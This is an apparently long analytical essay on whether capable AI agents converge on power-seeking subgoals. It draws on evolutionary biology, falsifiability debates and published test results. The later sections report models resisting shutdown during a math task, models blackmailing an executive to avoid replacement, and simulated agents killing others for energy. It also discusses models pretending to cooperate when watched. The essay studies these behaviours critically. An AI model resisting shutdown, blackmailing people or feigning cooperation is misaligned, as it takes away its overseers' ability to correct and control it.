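You can be unsure about all of this and still have reason to worry. You might be 80 percent confident that an agent has a suitable goal, 80 percent that it would find seeking power worth the risk, and 80 percent that nothing else would stop it. If the three are independent, the chance that it seeks power is about 51 percent. Tarsney remarks that a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

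## Does convergent evolution show that different optimizers reach the same solutions?

Unlike Sia and the dial agent, natural selection is a real optimizer, and it has operated for more than three billion years. It has no goals or foresight, yet it keeps producing organisms that are good at surviving and reproducing where they live. Separate lineages sometimes evolve similar solutions to the same problem, which biologists call convergent evolution. For example, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs both evolved flippers after their ancestors moved from land to sea. If convergence is common enough, someone could have predicted much of what evolution would produce without predicting individual mutations.

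### Would life turn out the same way twice?

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to some point in the distant past and letting it run again. He thought life would turn out differently. His main example was the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, when most of today's major animal groups appeared alongside many strange creatures that later died out. As Powell and Mariscal (2015) explain in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, Gould argued that no biologist could have picked out the survivors by how complex, specialized or common they were. Later animals inherited the survivors' body plans, so different survivors would have led to a very different world. Gould doubted that anything like humans would evolve again in a million replays.

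This claim is about how easily things could have gone differently, not about whether anyone could have predicted them. An observer 66 million years ago might have seen the asteroid coming and predicted that mammals would replace the dinosaurs, but Powell and Mariscal point out that the rise of the mammals would still have depended on an unlikely event. So a forecaster who knows enough about the present can sometimes predict an outcome that would not happen again if evolution were replayed. Convergence matters most to a forecaster who lacks that knowledge.

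Simon Conway Morris, also a paleontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from the many cases in which evolution has repeated itself. Eyes evolved separately in vertebrates and octopuses, and wings in birds, bats and insects. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (Conway Morris, 2010) reports that even the rotary motor that bacteria use to swim has a counterpart that evolved independently in the archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. In his view, physics allows only a few good ways to swim fast or form an image, and natural selection repeatedly produces them.

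Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, identify three assumptions behind this argument: the same challenges recur, each has only a few good solutions, and lineages reliably reach them. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, show how the second assumption can fail. Both feed on grubs inside dead wood. A woodpecker hammers with its beak and pulls the grubs out with a long tongue, while an aye-aye chisels with its teeth and uses a long, thin finger. Someone who predicted a beak in both cases would have been wrong about the aye-aye, though still right that an animal would evolve to dig out the grubs.

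### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The microbiologist Richard Lenski had started a small version of Gould's experiment the year before Gould wrote that nobody could perform it. Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. The populations were identical except for a harmless marker in half of them. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply for six or seven generations and use up a small supply of glucose. The researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations and can revive it later.

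The populations have mostly changed in the same direction. Over 50,000 generations, a typical population became about 70 percent fitter than the ancestor, while two typical populations differ in fitness by only a few percent (Lenski, 2017, *What is adaptation by natural selection?*). All 12 also evolved larger cells, started growing sooner after each transfer and lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*). At least three genes mutated in every population, though the exact mutations almost always differed.

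Somebody who knew only that the flasks contained a little glucose could have predicted that the bacteria would get better at growing on it, but not how they would do on other foods. After 2,000 generations, the populations' gains on maltose and lactose varied about a hundred times as much as their gains on glucose, because selection had acted on growth on glucose while growth on the other sugars had changed by chance. But when researchers moved bacteria from all 12 populations to maltose, their fitness on it quickly converged too.

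Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of replicate populations, covering 17 species. The populations usually reached similar fitness, but they often differed in the traits that produced it, and differed more in their genes. There were exceptions even among populations that began the same. In one study, five populations of algae adapted to high levels of carbon dioxide in two very different ways.

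### The population that used citrate

Lenski's flasks also contain citrate, at about 12 times the concentration of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it can't bring citrate into the cell. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the 12 populations used it.

In January 2003, one flask turned unusually cloudy. The researchers assumed that other bacteria had got in, threw the population away and restarted it from a frozen sample. By April it was cloudy again, and tests showed that descendants of the original clone were growing on the citrate. The first cells able to do this had appeared by generation 31,500.

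There were two likely explanations. The change might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made it possible. To find out which was right, Blount and others revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If a single rare mutation was enough, early and late samples should have produced citrate users equally often.

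| Replay | Cultures | New citrate users | Earliest sample that produced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | generation 30,500 |
| Cells left on citrate plates for 59 days | 340 | 5 | generation 32,000 |
| Larger plate experiment, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | generation 20,000 |

All 17 citrate users came from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. In the largest experiment alone, this could have been luck. About 71 percent of its cultures came from those later samples, so all eight of its citrate users would have come from them about 7 percent of the time even if the age of the sample made no difference. When Blount combined the three experiments and took into account how late the successful samples were, the probability of such a pattern by chance was below 1 in 10,000. History had therefore made the change more likely, but even in bacteria with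 the right background it happened only about once in 1.5 trillion cell divisions.

The decisive mutation copied the gene for a citrate transporter to a spot where a neighboring stretch of DNA switched it on in the presence of oxygen. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023) explains that access to citrate had been harmful until the population adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product of its own growth. That change in metabolism made access to citrate slightly useful. By then, mutations that greatly improved growth had also become scarce, so rivals did not immediately wipe out the first, weak citrate users. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) make this second point in their title, which describes the innovation as contingent on "maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides".

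Some biologists think the case has become too famous as an example of contingency. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, acknowledge that no second population in Lenski's experiment had begun using citrate after another 20 years. But their own group had obtained citrate-using *E. coli* by selecting directly for that ability, and the mutations were of the same kind as in Lenski's experiment. These results are compatible because the solution repeats when citrate is the only way to grow, but when there is also glucose to compete for, whether a population ever finds the solution depends on its earlier history.

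*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency* reports a more recent experiment that found both patterns in bacteria starved for long periods. Contingency here means that whether a mutation helps depends on which others the bacteria already have.

### Counting only the repeats

Bacteria in a flask have a short history and few niches to fill. For larger organisms and longer periods, biologists have to rely on natural replays of evolution. Some of the best known involve anoles, small lizards found on many Caribbean islands. On different islands, they separately evolved leg and tail lengths suited to the same kinds of habitat, as Jonathan Losos describes in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*. In field experiments, lizards that had to live on narrow perches evolved shorter legs.

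A list of convergent cases doesn't show how often convergence happens. Long saber-like teeth evolved at least five times in mammals. Five cases would be a success rate of 83 percent if six lineages had faced conditions that favored such teeth, but only 5 percent if a hundred had. Blount and colleagues note that biologists rarely know how many lineages faced the relevant conditions, because they notice convergence only after it has happened. Many other forms evolved only once, including elephants, chameleons and the platypus.

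New Zealand had no native ground-living mammals, so other animals took up some of the ways of life that such mammals have elsewhere. These include flightless parrots, giant insects and a bat that spends much of its time foraging on the ground. A prediction that New Zealand would have the usual ground-living mammals, or close copies of them, would have been badly wrong.

A second problem is that cases of convergence may not be independent. Marine sticklebacks colonized many Canadian lakes within the last 12,000 years, and the lake fish repeatedly lost most of their armor plates. According to Blount, they did so through the same version of a single gene, which their marine ancestors already carried, so the solution did not arise separately in each lake. Similarly, all anoles descend from one ancestral anole, so they started with similar bodies that could change in similar ways.

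Even very distant relatives can share some of this inheritance. Vertebrates, octopuses and insects all use some of the same genes to control how their eyes develop. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reports that similar traits in different species have often evolved through separate mutations in the same genes. This makes evolution more predictable, but it is not clearly evidence against Gould. If an accident long ago left a group of animals with only a few ways to change, they will keep evolving similar traits because of that accident.

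Powell and Mariscal argue that Gould's view predicts this pattern of repetition within large groups of animals and divergence between them. They criticize defenders of convergence for treating all cases alike, as though two sister species of lizard were as informative as an octopus and a human. All life on Earth also comes from a single run of evolution. In *Contingency and Convergence*, Powell (2020) partly defends Gould but argues that cognition is among the most likely exceptions to his view.

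### How coarse is the description?

Whether evolution has repeated itself also depends on how you describe the result. Birds, bats and insects converged if you count the ability to fly, but not if you count only matching structures. A bird's wing is a feathered arm, a bat's is skin stretched between long fingers, and an insect's is not a limb. Blount and colleagues concede that any line between convergence and non-convergence is somewhat arbitrary.

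A coarse description is generally more likely to repeat than a detailed one, as fitness did in Lenski's flasks. A chess forecaster likewise gives up detail for reliability by predicting a win rather than a sequence of moves. Forecasters should choose the level of description before they see the result, because afterward they can nearly always find a level at which two animals match.

The means can become predictable too when the function imposes enough requirements. Suppose two genes have activity levels *x* and *y*, and selection requires only that x + y = 10. One lineage could settle at 3 and 7, and another at 8 and 2. If selection also requires that x − y = 4, the only solution is x = 7 and y = 3. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, simulated this with 50 regulatory genes and 20 lineages that had drifted apart.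 When selection acted on only a few traits, the lineages reached the same result with different patterns of gene activity, mostly staying close to where they had started. As the number of traits approached 50, they converged on one pattern. The convergence was weaker if the effects of the genes could also evolve, because that gave lineages new ways to meet the same requirements.

This offers another explanation for why distant lineages build eyes with the same genes. Few combinations of the available genes may be able to build something so complex, so the lineages could have come to use the same ones without inheriting a primitive eye. The simulation shows only that this could have happened.

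### From wings to subgoals

Traits that help with many ways of life are the closest parallel in evolution to the instrumental subgoals on Bostrom's list. Eyes help both a hawk hunting a mouse and the mouse trying to escape. Seed-eating birds, insect-eating bats and nectar-eating insects all benefit from wings. If different ways of life are loosely like different final goals, the repeated evolution of eyes and wings is some evidence that the same means can serve very different ends.

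The parallel is loose, though, because natural selection favors reproductive success in every lineage. The convergence of Lenski's 12 populations is more like what you would expect from training an AI 12 times on one task than from building 12 AIs with different goals.

Survival is an even weaker case. Nearly all organisms take in energy and avoid danger because lineages that didn't left no descendants. An AI system that developers train to prove theorems, and switch off after each proof, has not been through that filter. It might still protect itself because it expects to prove more theorems that way, but that is the argument from instrumental convergence, and the biological evidence doesn't strengthen it. Even in nature, selection favors reproduction over survival when the two conflict. Pacific salmon, for example, stop eating, swim upriver to spawn, and then die.

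Evolution's failures to converge are also less informative about agents that can plan. Eleven populations spent decades surrounded by citrate they couldn't use, because natural selection does not favor a mutation for what it might make possible later. A planning agent could notice the citrate and take several steps with no immediate benefit in order to use it. So we should expect capable planners to miss fewer opportunities than bacteria do, and to be less bound by their history.

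This applies to a finished agent, but not necessarily to the training that produced it. Training usually changes a network in small steps, each of which tends to improve its current score. The goals a system acquires might therefore depend on the order of those steps, much as the ability to use citrate depended on earlier mutations. Two systems could then be equally good at finding ways to reach their goals and still have different goals.

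The same counting problems apply to AI systems. Today's chatbots learn from much of the same human writing by similar methods, so ten of them resisting shutdown would be more like ten species of anole than ten separate origins of the eye. We would also need to know how many systems had the same opportunity to resist and did not, and to decide in advance what counts as resisting. "The system will acquire resources" is about as coarse as "something will eat the grubs", and many different behaviors would fit it. A forecast that a system will copy itself to another computer is closer to predicting a beak, because it is more likely to be wrong but much easier to check.

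## Is the claim of instrumental convergence unfalsifiable?

A forecast that an AI "will acquire resources" fits so many kinds of behavior that some critics doubt anything could show it wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to be falsifiable, meaning some possible observation would count against it. A vague forecast can still meet this standard if it rules out some possible observation.

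### A rug with diamonds and meanders

Hayek defended vague forecasts in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964). If he told you that the rug in his study had a pattern of diamonds and meanders, you would not know its size, its colors or how the shapes were arranged. But you could look, and a striped rug would prove him wrong. He called forecasts like this pattern predictions.

Hayek thought that in some fields we may never be able to predict anything more exact than a kind of pattern. Economists can write equations that connect the prices and quantities of everything for sale, but nobody could gather enough data to solve them for next month's price of bread. Hayek described such a theory as "destined to remain 'algebraic'" because nobody can replace its letters with numbers, though we can still use it to predict what kind of pattern will appear.

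Hayek's best example was Darwin's theory of evolution. Biologists can't use natural selection to work out which species will be alive in a million years, but some observations would refute the theory. Hayek imagined horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings, or people cutting a hind paw off every dog in a family for generations until puppies were born without one. He admitted that theories become less falsifiable as scientists move on to more complex subjects, and thought scientists had to accept this.

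In an introduction to a reprint of *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, Moldoveanu questions whether theories of complex phenomena must always be harder to falsify. Physicists can't predict the distant future of a chaotic system, but they can calculate the conditions under which an orderly system becomes chaotic, and an experiment can check the calculation. A vague forecast of what a system will do may therefore lead to an exact forecast of the point at which its behavior changes. For example, the agent that could expect 0.3 from cooperating should try to seize near-total power only if its chance of success is above 31 percent. Nobody could foresee its plan, but an experimenter could vary its chance of success and see when it stops cooperating.

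### How much does a forecast rule out?

Popper used "empirical content" to mean how much a theory rules out. For example, the claim that a planet's orbit is a circle has more content than the claim that it is an ellipse, because it allows fewer orbits. Three points are enough to fix a circle, so a fourth observation of the planet can show that the orbit isn't one. An ellipse takes five points to fix, so showing that the orbit isn't an ellipse generally takes a sixth.

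We can roughly measure a forecast's content by how often it would be wrong if someone made it without knowing anything about the case. The chances in this table are only illustrative.

| Forecast | Chance of being right by luck | Share of cases ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| White will move a knight to f5 next | 1 in 32 | 97% |
| White will win | 1 in 3 | 67% |
| The AI will copy itself to another computer without permission | 1 in 100 | 99% |
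| The AI will seek resources in some form | 4 in 5 | 20% |

A more specific forecast is no better if it is wrong. A weak chess player who names a strong engine's next move will usually be wrong, while "White will win" rules out two of the three possible results and is nearly always right when the engine plays White. "The AI will seek resources" might be right just as often, but largely because it rules out so little, since almost any useful program requests memory, data or processor time.

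The philosopher Scott Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, puts predictions on a scale from 0, which rules out nothing, to 1, which rules out every possible event except one. Hayek was mainly concerned with what Scheall calls the data problem, in which forecasters know which variables matter but can't measure them all. Scheall adds a "theory problem", in which forecasters don't know all the variables, so perfect data would still leave gaps in the predicted pattern.

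Forecasts of shared subgoals have both problems. We know that an agent's choice depends on how long its goal will take and what it would risk by seeking power, but we often can't measure either. The choice may also depend on features of the agent's psychology that nobody has thought of. Scheall points out, though, that some variables matter more than others, so a forecaster who knows a few important ones can do better than one who knows many minor ones. For an agent like Gallow's, which only has to fetch a quart of milk, knowing the length of the task may be enough to make a forecast.

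### A theory that fits whatever happens?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, three founders of the AI company Mechanize, made the best-known accusation of unfalsifiability in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argued that a theory about the results of today's training methods should have testable consequences for today's systems. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligence, they wrote, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

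Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training didn't cover, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it acted friendly, and many goals could produce that behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could have many motives, including a plan to poison everyone, but they argue it would be silly to suspect such a plan without specific evidence.

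Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain events only after they happen. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as a model's blackmail in a test and a chatbot's antisemitic outbursts as what you would expect if AIs had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that humans also blackmail and hate each other, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better. In a LessWrong reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. brings up the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o shared with some Claude models. That fascination is harder to call human, but neither theory would have led anyone to predict it.

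Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also write that it "would most naturally predict" plots to kill everyone. If so, the theory made a prediction that failed, which can't happen to an unfalsifiable theory. Perhaps they mean that the obvious version of the theory is false, and that its defenders have retreated to a version that rules out much less.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the whole case for doom, and much of its criticism does not address instrumental convergence. It argues at length about whether training gives AIs goals unlike ours and whether developers can make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear. Yudkowsky and Soares could be wrong about both, and agents with different goals could still tend to share subgoals. Whether an AI's drives are alien or human matters even less here, since a person with ordinary human goals also has uses for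 money and reasons to stay alive. One reader made a similar point, that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

But two of the criticisms do apply to instrumental convergence. The cookie example shows that counting possible motives can be misleading if we don't ask how common they are. Thorstad made the same complaint about the theorems. And if capable agents generally seek power, people who use AI every day might have expected to see some sign of it by now.

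*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, another LessWrong post, objects instead that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work lists separate routes to extinction, so that whenever a critic rules out one, another remains. A list of subgoals can have the same effect. Suppose a forecaster predicts that an agent will pursue survival, resources, better technology, better thinking or a fixed goal, and an agent with no strategic motive has a 30 percent chance of appearing to pursue each one. If these chances are independent, 83 percent of such agents will appear to pursue at least one. The forecaster should get much less credit for predicting "something on the list" than for naming the subgoal in advance.

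### Does a logical argument need evidence?

Another reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replied that many arguments about AI risk are necessarily logical rather than empirical, so a lack of evidence doesn't rebut them. This is right about theorems such as Turner and colleagues', which no experiment can refute if the proof is valid. But a theorem applies to a real system only if the system meets its assumptions, and we need evidence to find out whether it does.

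Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the objection that an agent may not pursue everything useful to it also applies to shutdown. Even if staying in operation is useful to an agent, it may still accept shutdown because it respects people's wishes, or because continuing would cause a catastrophe that harms its other goals. The appeal to logic defends only the claim that survival is useful for a goal, so forecasts of what agents will do need evidence about the agents.

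A conditional claim can be falsifiable. "If you drop this glass, it will break" is a clear prediction, though you have to drop the glass to test it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts conditional statements as predictions, along with claims that something is impossible. The law of conservation of energy, for example, predicts that every perpetual motion machine will fail. So "a capable agent with a long-term goal will seek resources" can be a prediction too, provided we can tell when an agent is capable and has a long-term goal.

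Another possible defense is Hayek's argument that a forecast with little content still has some. That seems right, but such a forecast gains little support when it succeeds. Suppose that 95 percent of AIs would seek resources in some form if instrumental convergence were true, and 80 percent would if it were false. Each AI that does so raises the odds that the claim is true by a factor of only 1.2, while each one that doesn't cuts them to a quarter of what they were. Now suppose that 30 percent would copy themselves without permission if the claim were true, and 1 percent would if it were false. A single AI doing this would raise the odds thirtyfold.

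Darwin's theory needed more than vague successes to earn its reputation. Biologists combine it with facts about particular organisms to make sharper predictions, such as that bacteria living on scarce glucose will evolve to grow better on it. People who forecast an AI's subgoals could likewise combine instrumental convergence with facts about the AI's task, options and training.

### "Not capable enough yet"

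The most important reply, from S.K., is that no known model could take over the world or keep itself running without people. A model that destroyed humanity would gain nothing, and a model that doesn't believe it can escape may not try. If so, the absence of attempts is weak evidence about what more capable models would do.

Critics are right to be wary of this reply, because it could excuse any negative result. In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, Scheall imagines someone who believes that all swans are white and hears about black swans in Australia. This person could keep this belief by supposing that the Australian climate makes birdwatchers see colors wrongly. Popper accepted that no disproof is ever conclusive, because people can always save a theory by adding an excuse. But a good excuse follows from the theory itself, and people can check it without assuming that the theory is true.

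The excuse that a system is not capable enough does follow from the theory. The reasoning in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* implies that an agent has no instrumental reason to attempt a takeover that has no chance of success. If a system did attempt such a hopeless takeover, that would be better evidence that it had made a mistake, or was playing a role learned from science fiction, than that it had planned well.

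Testers can also independently check the excuse that a system lacked the ability. AI researchers distinguish a system's "propensity", meaning what it tends to choose to do, from what it is able to do. If a model can copy its files to another computer when a tester tells it to, lack of ability doesn't explain why it never does so unprompted. It might still fail to identify the copy as useful, but testers can check that too by asking it to list ways to make sure a task gets finished.

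An agent that can't conquer the world can still do many smaller things to protect itself or gain resources, such as keeping a password it no longer needs, asking for a larger budget or disabling a script that would turn it off. It is reasonable to explain the absence of takeovers by saying that models aren't capable enough yet, but that is a much worse explanation if they also don't take small steps that are easy and would clearly help them.

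A model's mistakes should also be evidence of its motives. Suppose a model wants power and holds back only because it expects to fail. If it gets a million opportunities and wrongly judges one in 10,000 of them to be promising, we should see about 100 clumsy attempts. If we see none, the model may be very good at judging its chances, or it may not be looking for opportunities. Copies of one model will often make the same judgment, so this evidence is weaker than a million independent judgments would be. The argument is still a reason to doubt that inability is all that holds current models back.

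Whatever standard of capability defenders choose, they have to apply it to results that support the claim as well as results that count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares count the blackmail and several models' willingness to let a person die in a test as evidence for their view. If those models were capable enough for their bad behavior to count, their good behavior in similar tests counts too.

The possibility of deception also makes the claim hard to test. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that the arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable but adds that they may still be true. If someone cites well-behaved models as evidence against these arguments, others can reply that future AIs will be very different, or that today's are only pretending. The author suggests that a full understanding of models' internal workings might rule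 out pretense, but thinks this is a lot to ask.

Testers may be able to check the claim by varying whether a model has reason to believe it is being watched, since a model that only pretends to be cooperative should behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching. S.K. warns that leading models probably know when people are testing them, which makes such tests harder but not impossible. Asking a model about its intentions is easier but much less informative. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but weak evidence about what a model would do, since developers train models to give answers like that.

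The claim is hard to test safely on an AI that could defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that developers must get a superintelligence right on the first try, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many levels of power between powerless and unstoppable. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage. If they are right, researchers will have plenty of chances to test the claim before an AI could defeat humanity. Good results from those tests would still not show what an agent would do if it had a much better chance of winning.

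### Omohundro's paper as a prediction

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues assessed one statement of instrumental convergence, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, along with four other famous claims about AI. They tried to extract the most reasonable falsifiable version of each claim and then uncover its hidden assumptions. In one of Omohundro's examples, a computer built only to play chess well goes on to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, because all of this helps it play chess.

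They separated the weak claim that an AI of an ordinary design could develop the drives on Omohundro's list from the strong claim that it very likely would. They judged the weak claim nearly certain, because each step in Omohundro's story makes the AI better at achieving its original goal. They thought the strong claim was plausible but needed assumptions that Omohundro had not defended.

By Popper's standard, the weak claim that an AI could develop these drives is unfalsifiable, even though Armstrong and colleagues found it nearly certain. Finding one AI with the drives would prove it, but no observation could refute it, because the next AI might always be the exception. The strong claim is falsifiable, though not by a single case. Anyone who switches to the weak claim when the strong one is challenged gives up the ability to forecast what AIs will do.

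Armstrong and colleagues offered humans as possible counterexamples to the strong claim. Many people don't try to become more rational, and some turn down careers that would give them power. Omohundro had cited the human desire for self-improvement as support for the claim, so people who lack that desire should count as evidence against it. Defenders of the strong claim have to assume either that AIs will have different motives from a large share of humanity or that these people would change their minds if they became superintelligent.

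A second hidden assumption is in Omohundro's argument that AIs will turn themselves into maximizers of a precise measure of value. He argues that agents who don't can lose money to anyone who exploits their inconsistencies. Armstrong and colleagues respond that people are inconsistent too, and sometimes buy useless extended warranties, but seldom let others exploit them repeatedly. An AI might accept small losses rather than risk losing something it values by rebuilding its own mind. The pressure to change would be stronger in a competitive environment.

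Saying that an AI maximizes some measure of value doesn't imply the drives either, because a complicated enough measure, like the goal "to perform exactly these actions", fits any series of decisions, including obediently shutting down. The drives follow only if the AI's values are fairly simple and it would sacrifice almost anything else for them. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues thought this assumption was relatively justified, since human morality looked too complicated to write into a program. Knowing about morality is different from caring about it, but today's models learn a great deal about human morality from text, so the assumption needs a new defense.

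Armstrong and colleagues also suggest a more modest use for Omohundro's work. Economists know that real shoppers don't behave exactly as supply and demand curves imply, but they use the curves as a starting point and ask what makes a particular market different. Developers could use Omohundro's agent in the same way, by explaining why their own system would not behave like it. This seems sensible, but even if it helped developers, it would not confirm the strong claim, because a simplified model can be helpful even when no real AI behaves the way it describes.

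### What would count against the claim?

The claim worth testing is that most capable agents with long-term goals about the world will pursue survival and resources when doing so would help them achieve those goals. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not evidence against this, and neither is a system that can't pursue survival or resources even when told to. If developers train an agent to accept shutdown and it does, that suggests the training worked, but it doesn't refute the claim. However, if developers train every agent this way and it always works, the claim will no longer predict anything about the agents that exist.

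One agent that doesn't pursue a subgoal can't refute the claim that most agents would, but a large enough group of such agents can. Suppose "most" means at least 90 percent, and a tester studies 20 agents that meet the claim's conditions. If the claim is true and the agents are independent, the chance that ten or fewer will pursue the subgoal is only about 1 in 140,000. Twenty models that learned from much the same text would provide far less evidence, because they wouldn't be independent.

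A forecaster should commit to the subgoal, the conditions and the threshold before seeing the results. Some of the following observations would then count against the forecast itself. Others would suggest that agents do what it predicts for another reason, such as habit, imitation of people or a misunderstanding:

- Fewer than half of a varied group of suitable agents pursue the subgoal.
- Agents resist shutdown as often after finishing their task as they do halfway through it.
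- Agents with ten-second tasks gather resources as eagerly as agents with ten-year projects.
- An agent behaves the same way whether it has a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of getting what it wants by seeking power.
- As agents get better at planning, they pursue the subgoal less often, although developers have done nothing more to discourage it.
- Agents trained on human writing pursue the subgoal, while equally capable agents trained without it do not.
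- The behavior disappears when testers make it clear what they want the agent to do.

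## Do AI systems pursue these subgoals when tested?

An AI agent that resists shutdown may have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off, which is the instrumental reason Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But it may also have misread its instructions, suspected a test, played a character who wants to live, or repeated a pattern from human writing. The resulting behavior can look the same in a transcript, but only the first explanation would make it evidence for instrumental convergence. Researchers have run many tests of shutdown resistance since 2025, and some separate these explanations much better than others.

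### A math test with an off switch

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen language models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model was warned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) found a way to keep answering problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the researchers had told the models to solve the problems and shutdown would get in the way. The follow-up is harder to dismiss, because Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time after the researchers told the models to allow shutdown. The same instruction cut resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the researchers wrote that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

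In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind rebuilt the test to find out why models resist. They ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem. Looking around first counted as a failure, so their figures aren't comparable with Palisade's.

| Instructions to the model | Compliance |
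|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Same, with shutdown taking clear priority and an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with the shutdown request arriving only after the last answer | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. (A perfect record over 1,000 runs still leaves room for a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.)

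Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive. The user had given the model two conflicting orders. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 percent of those failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

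One reader didn't think the instructions were so ambiguous, arguing that someone told to take a quiz, and to let go of their pen if anyone comes to take it, wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied by comparing the test to an escape room where a player has just spotted the key when a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. The player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to get the key anyway.

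The last row of the table matters most for instrumental convergence. An agent with a drive to survive should resist whether or not it has finished its task, while an agent that resists only for the sake of its task has no reason to resist afterward. All three models complied when the request came after the task, which counts against a survival drive and fits instrumental reasoning. The result also fits the possibility that the models were confused by conflicting orders, because moving the request to the end removed the conflict.

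Readers of the post argued about whether such behavior is instrumental convergence. One thought that the models do infer that staying on would help, but that this isn't enough to make them override explicit instructions. The researcher distinguished a "narrow" form, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, from a "general" tendency to preserve itself that training builds in and that carries over between tasks. The math test was at most evidence of the narrow form. The reader answered that a model could behave in much the same way without a separate general tendency, because if staying on helps with nearly every task, the model can rediscover this in each new conversation.

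The reader seems right that the theory doesn't require a lasting drive, but whether a model has one affects what developers can do. If a model takes its goals from the prompt, developers can add a rule to the prompt that overrides the task, which the researcher found reassuring. The reader doubted that anyone could list every harmful subgoal in a prompt, and expected instrumental reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

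In an Anthropic test, models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. In one version, the model had no explicit goal, and the emails said that its replacement would have exactly the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This result is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than the math test, though it sounds more alarming, because an agent has much less instrumental reason to fight its replacement if the successor will pursue the same goals. Some models did doubt that the priorities were really the same, which would give them more reason to resist. Others mostly reasoned that their shutdown must be bad because they had served the company well. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

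*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) treats the results from Palisade, Anthropic and Apollo Research as consistent evidence, because separate organizations found similar behavior using different methods. But all three groups put a model with a goal under an artificial threat, so the same confounds could have affected all the tests. This makes their agreement less persuasive than it would be if the tests had different weaknesses. Chin notes that none of the groups claims that today's models have a stake in their own existence.

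### Agents that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) first tested models without giving them a task. They used a version of Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents compete for food on a grid. Each agent uses up energy, dies when it runs out, and can share energy with other agents or kill them to take theirs.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked its neighbor in 83 percent of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have "genuine survival instincts".

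GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent when the researchers added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. They take the drop as a sign that the model wasn't just playing a game when it attacked earlier. It could equally mean that the model acts out whatever story the prompt suggests. The original prompt listed killing for energy among a few possible actions and asked each agent for its "thoughts and feelings", so a model could easily have taken it for survival fiction.

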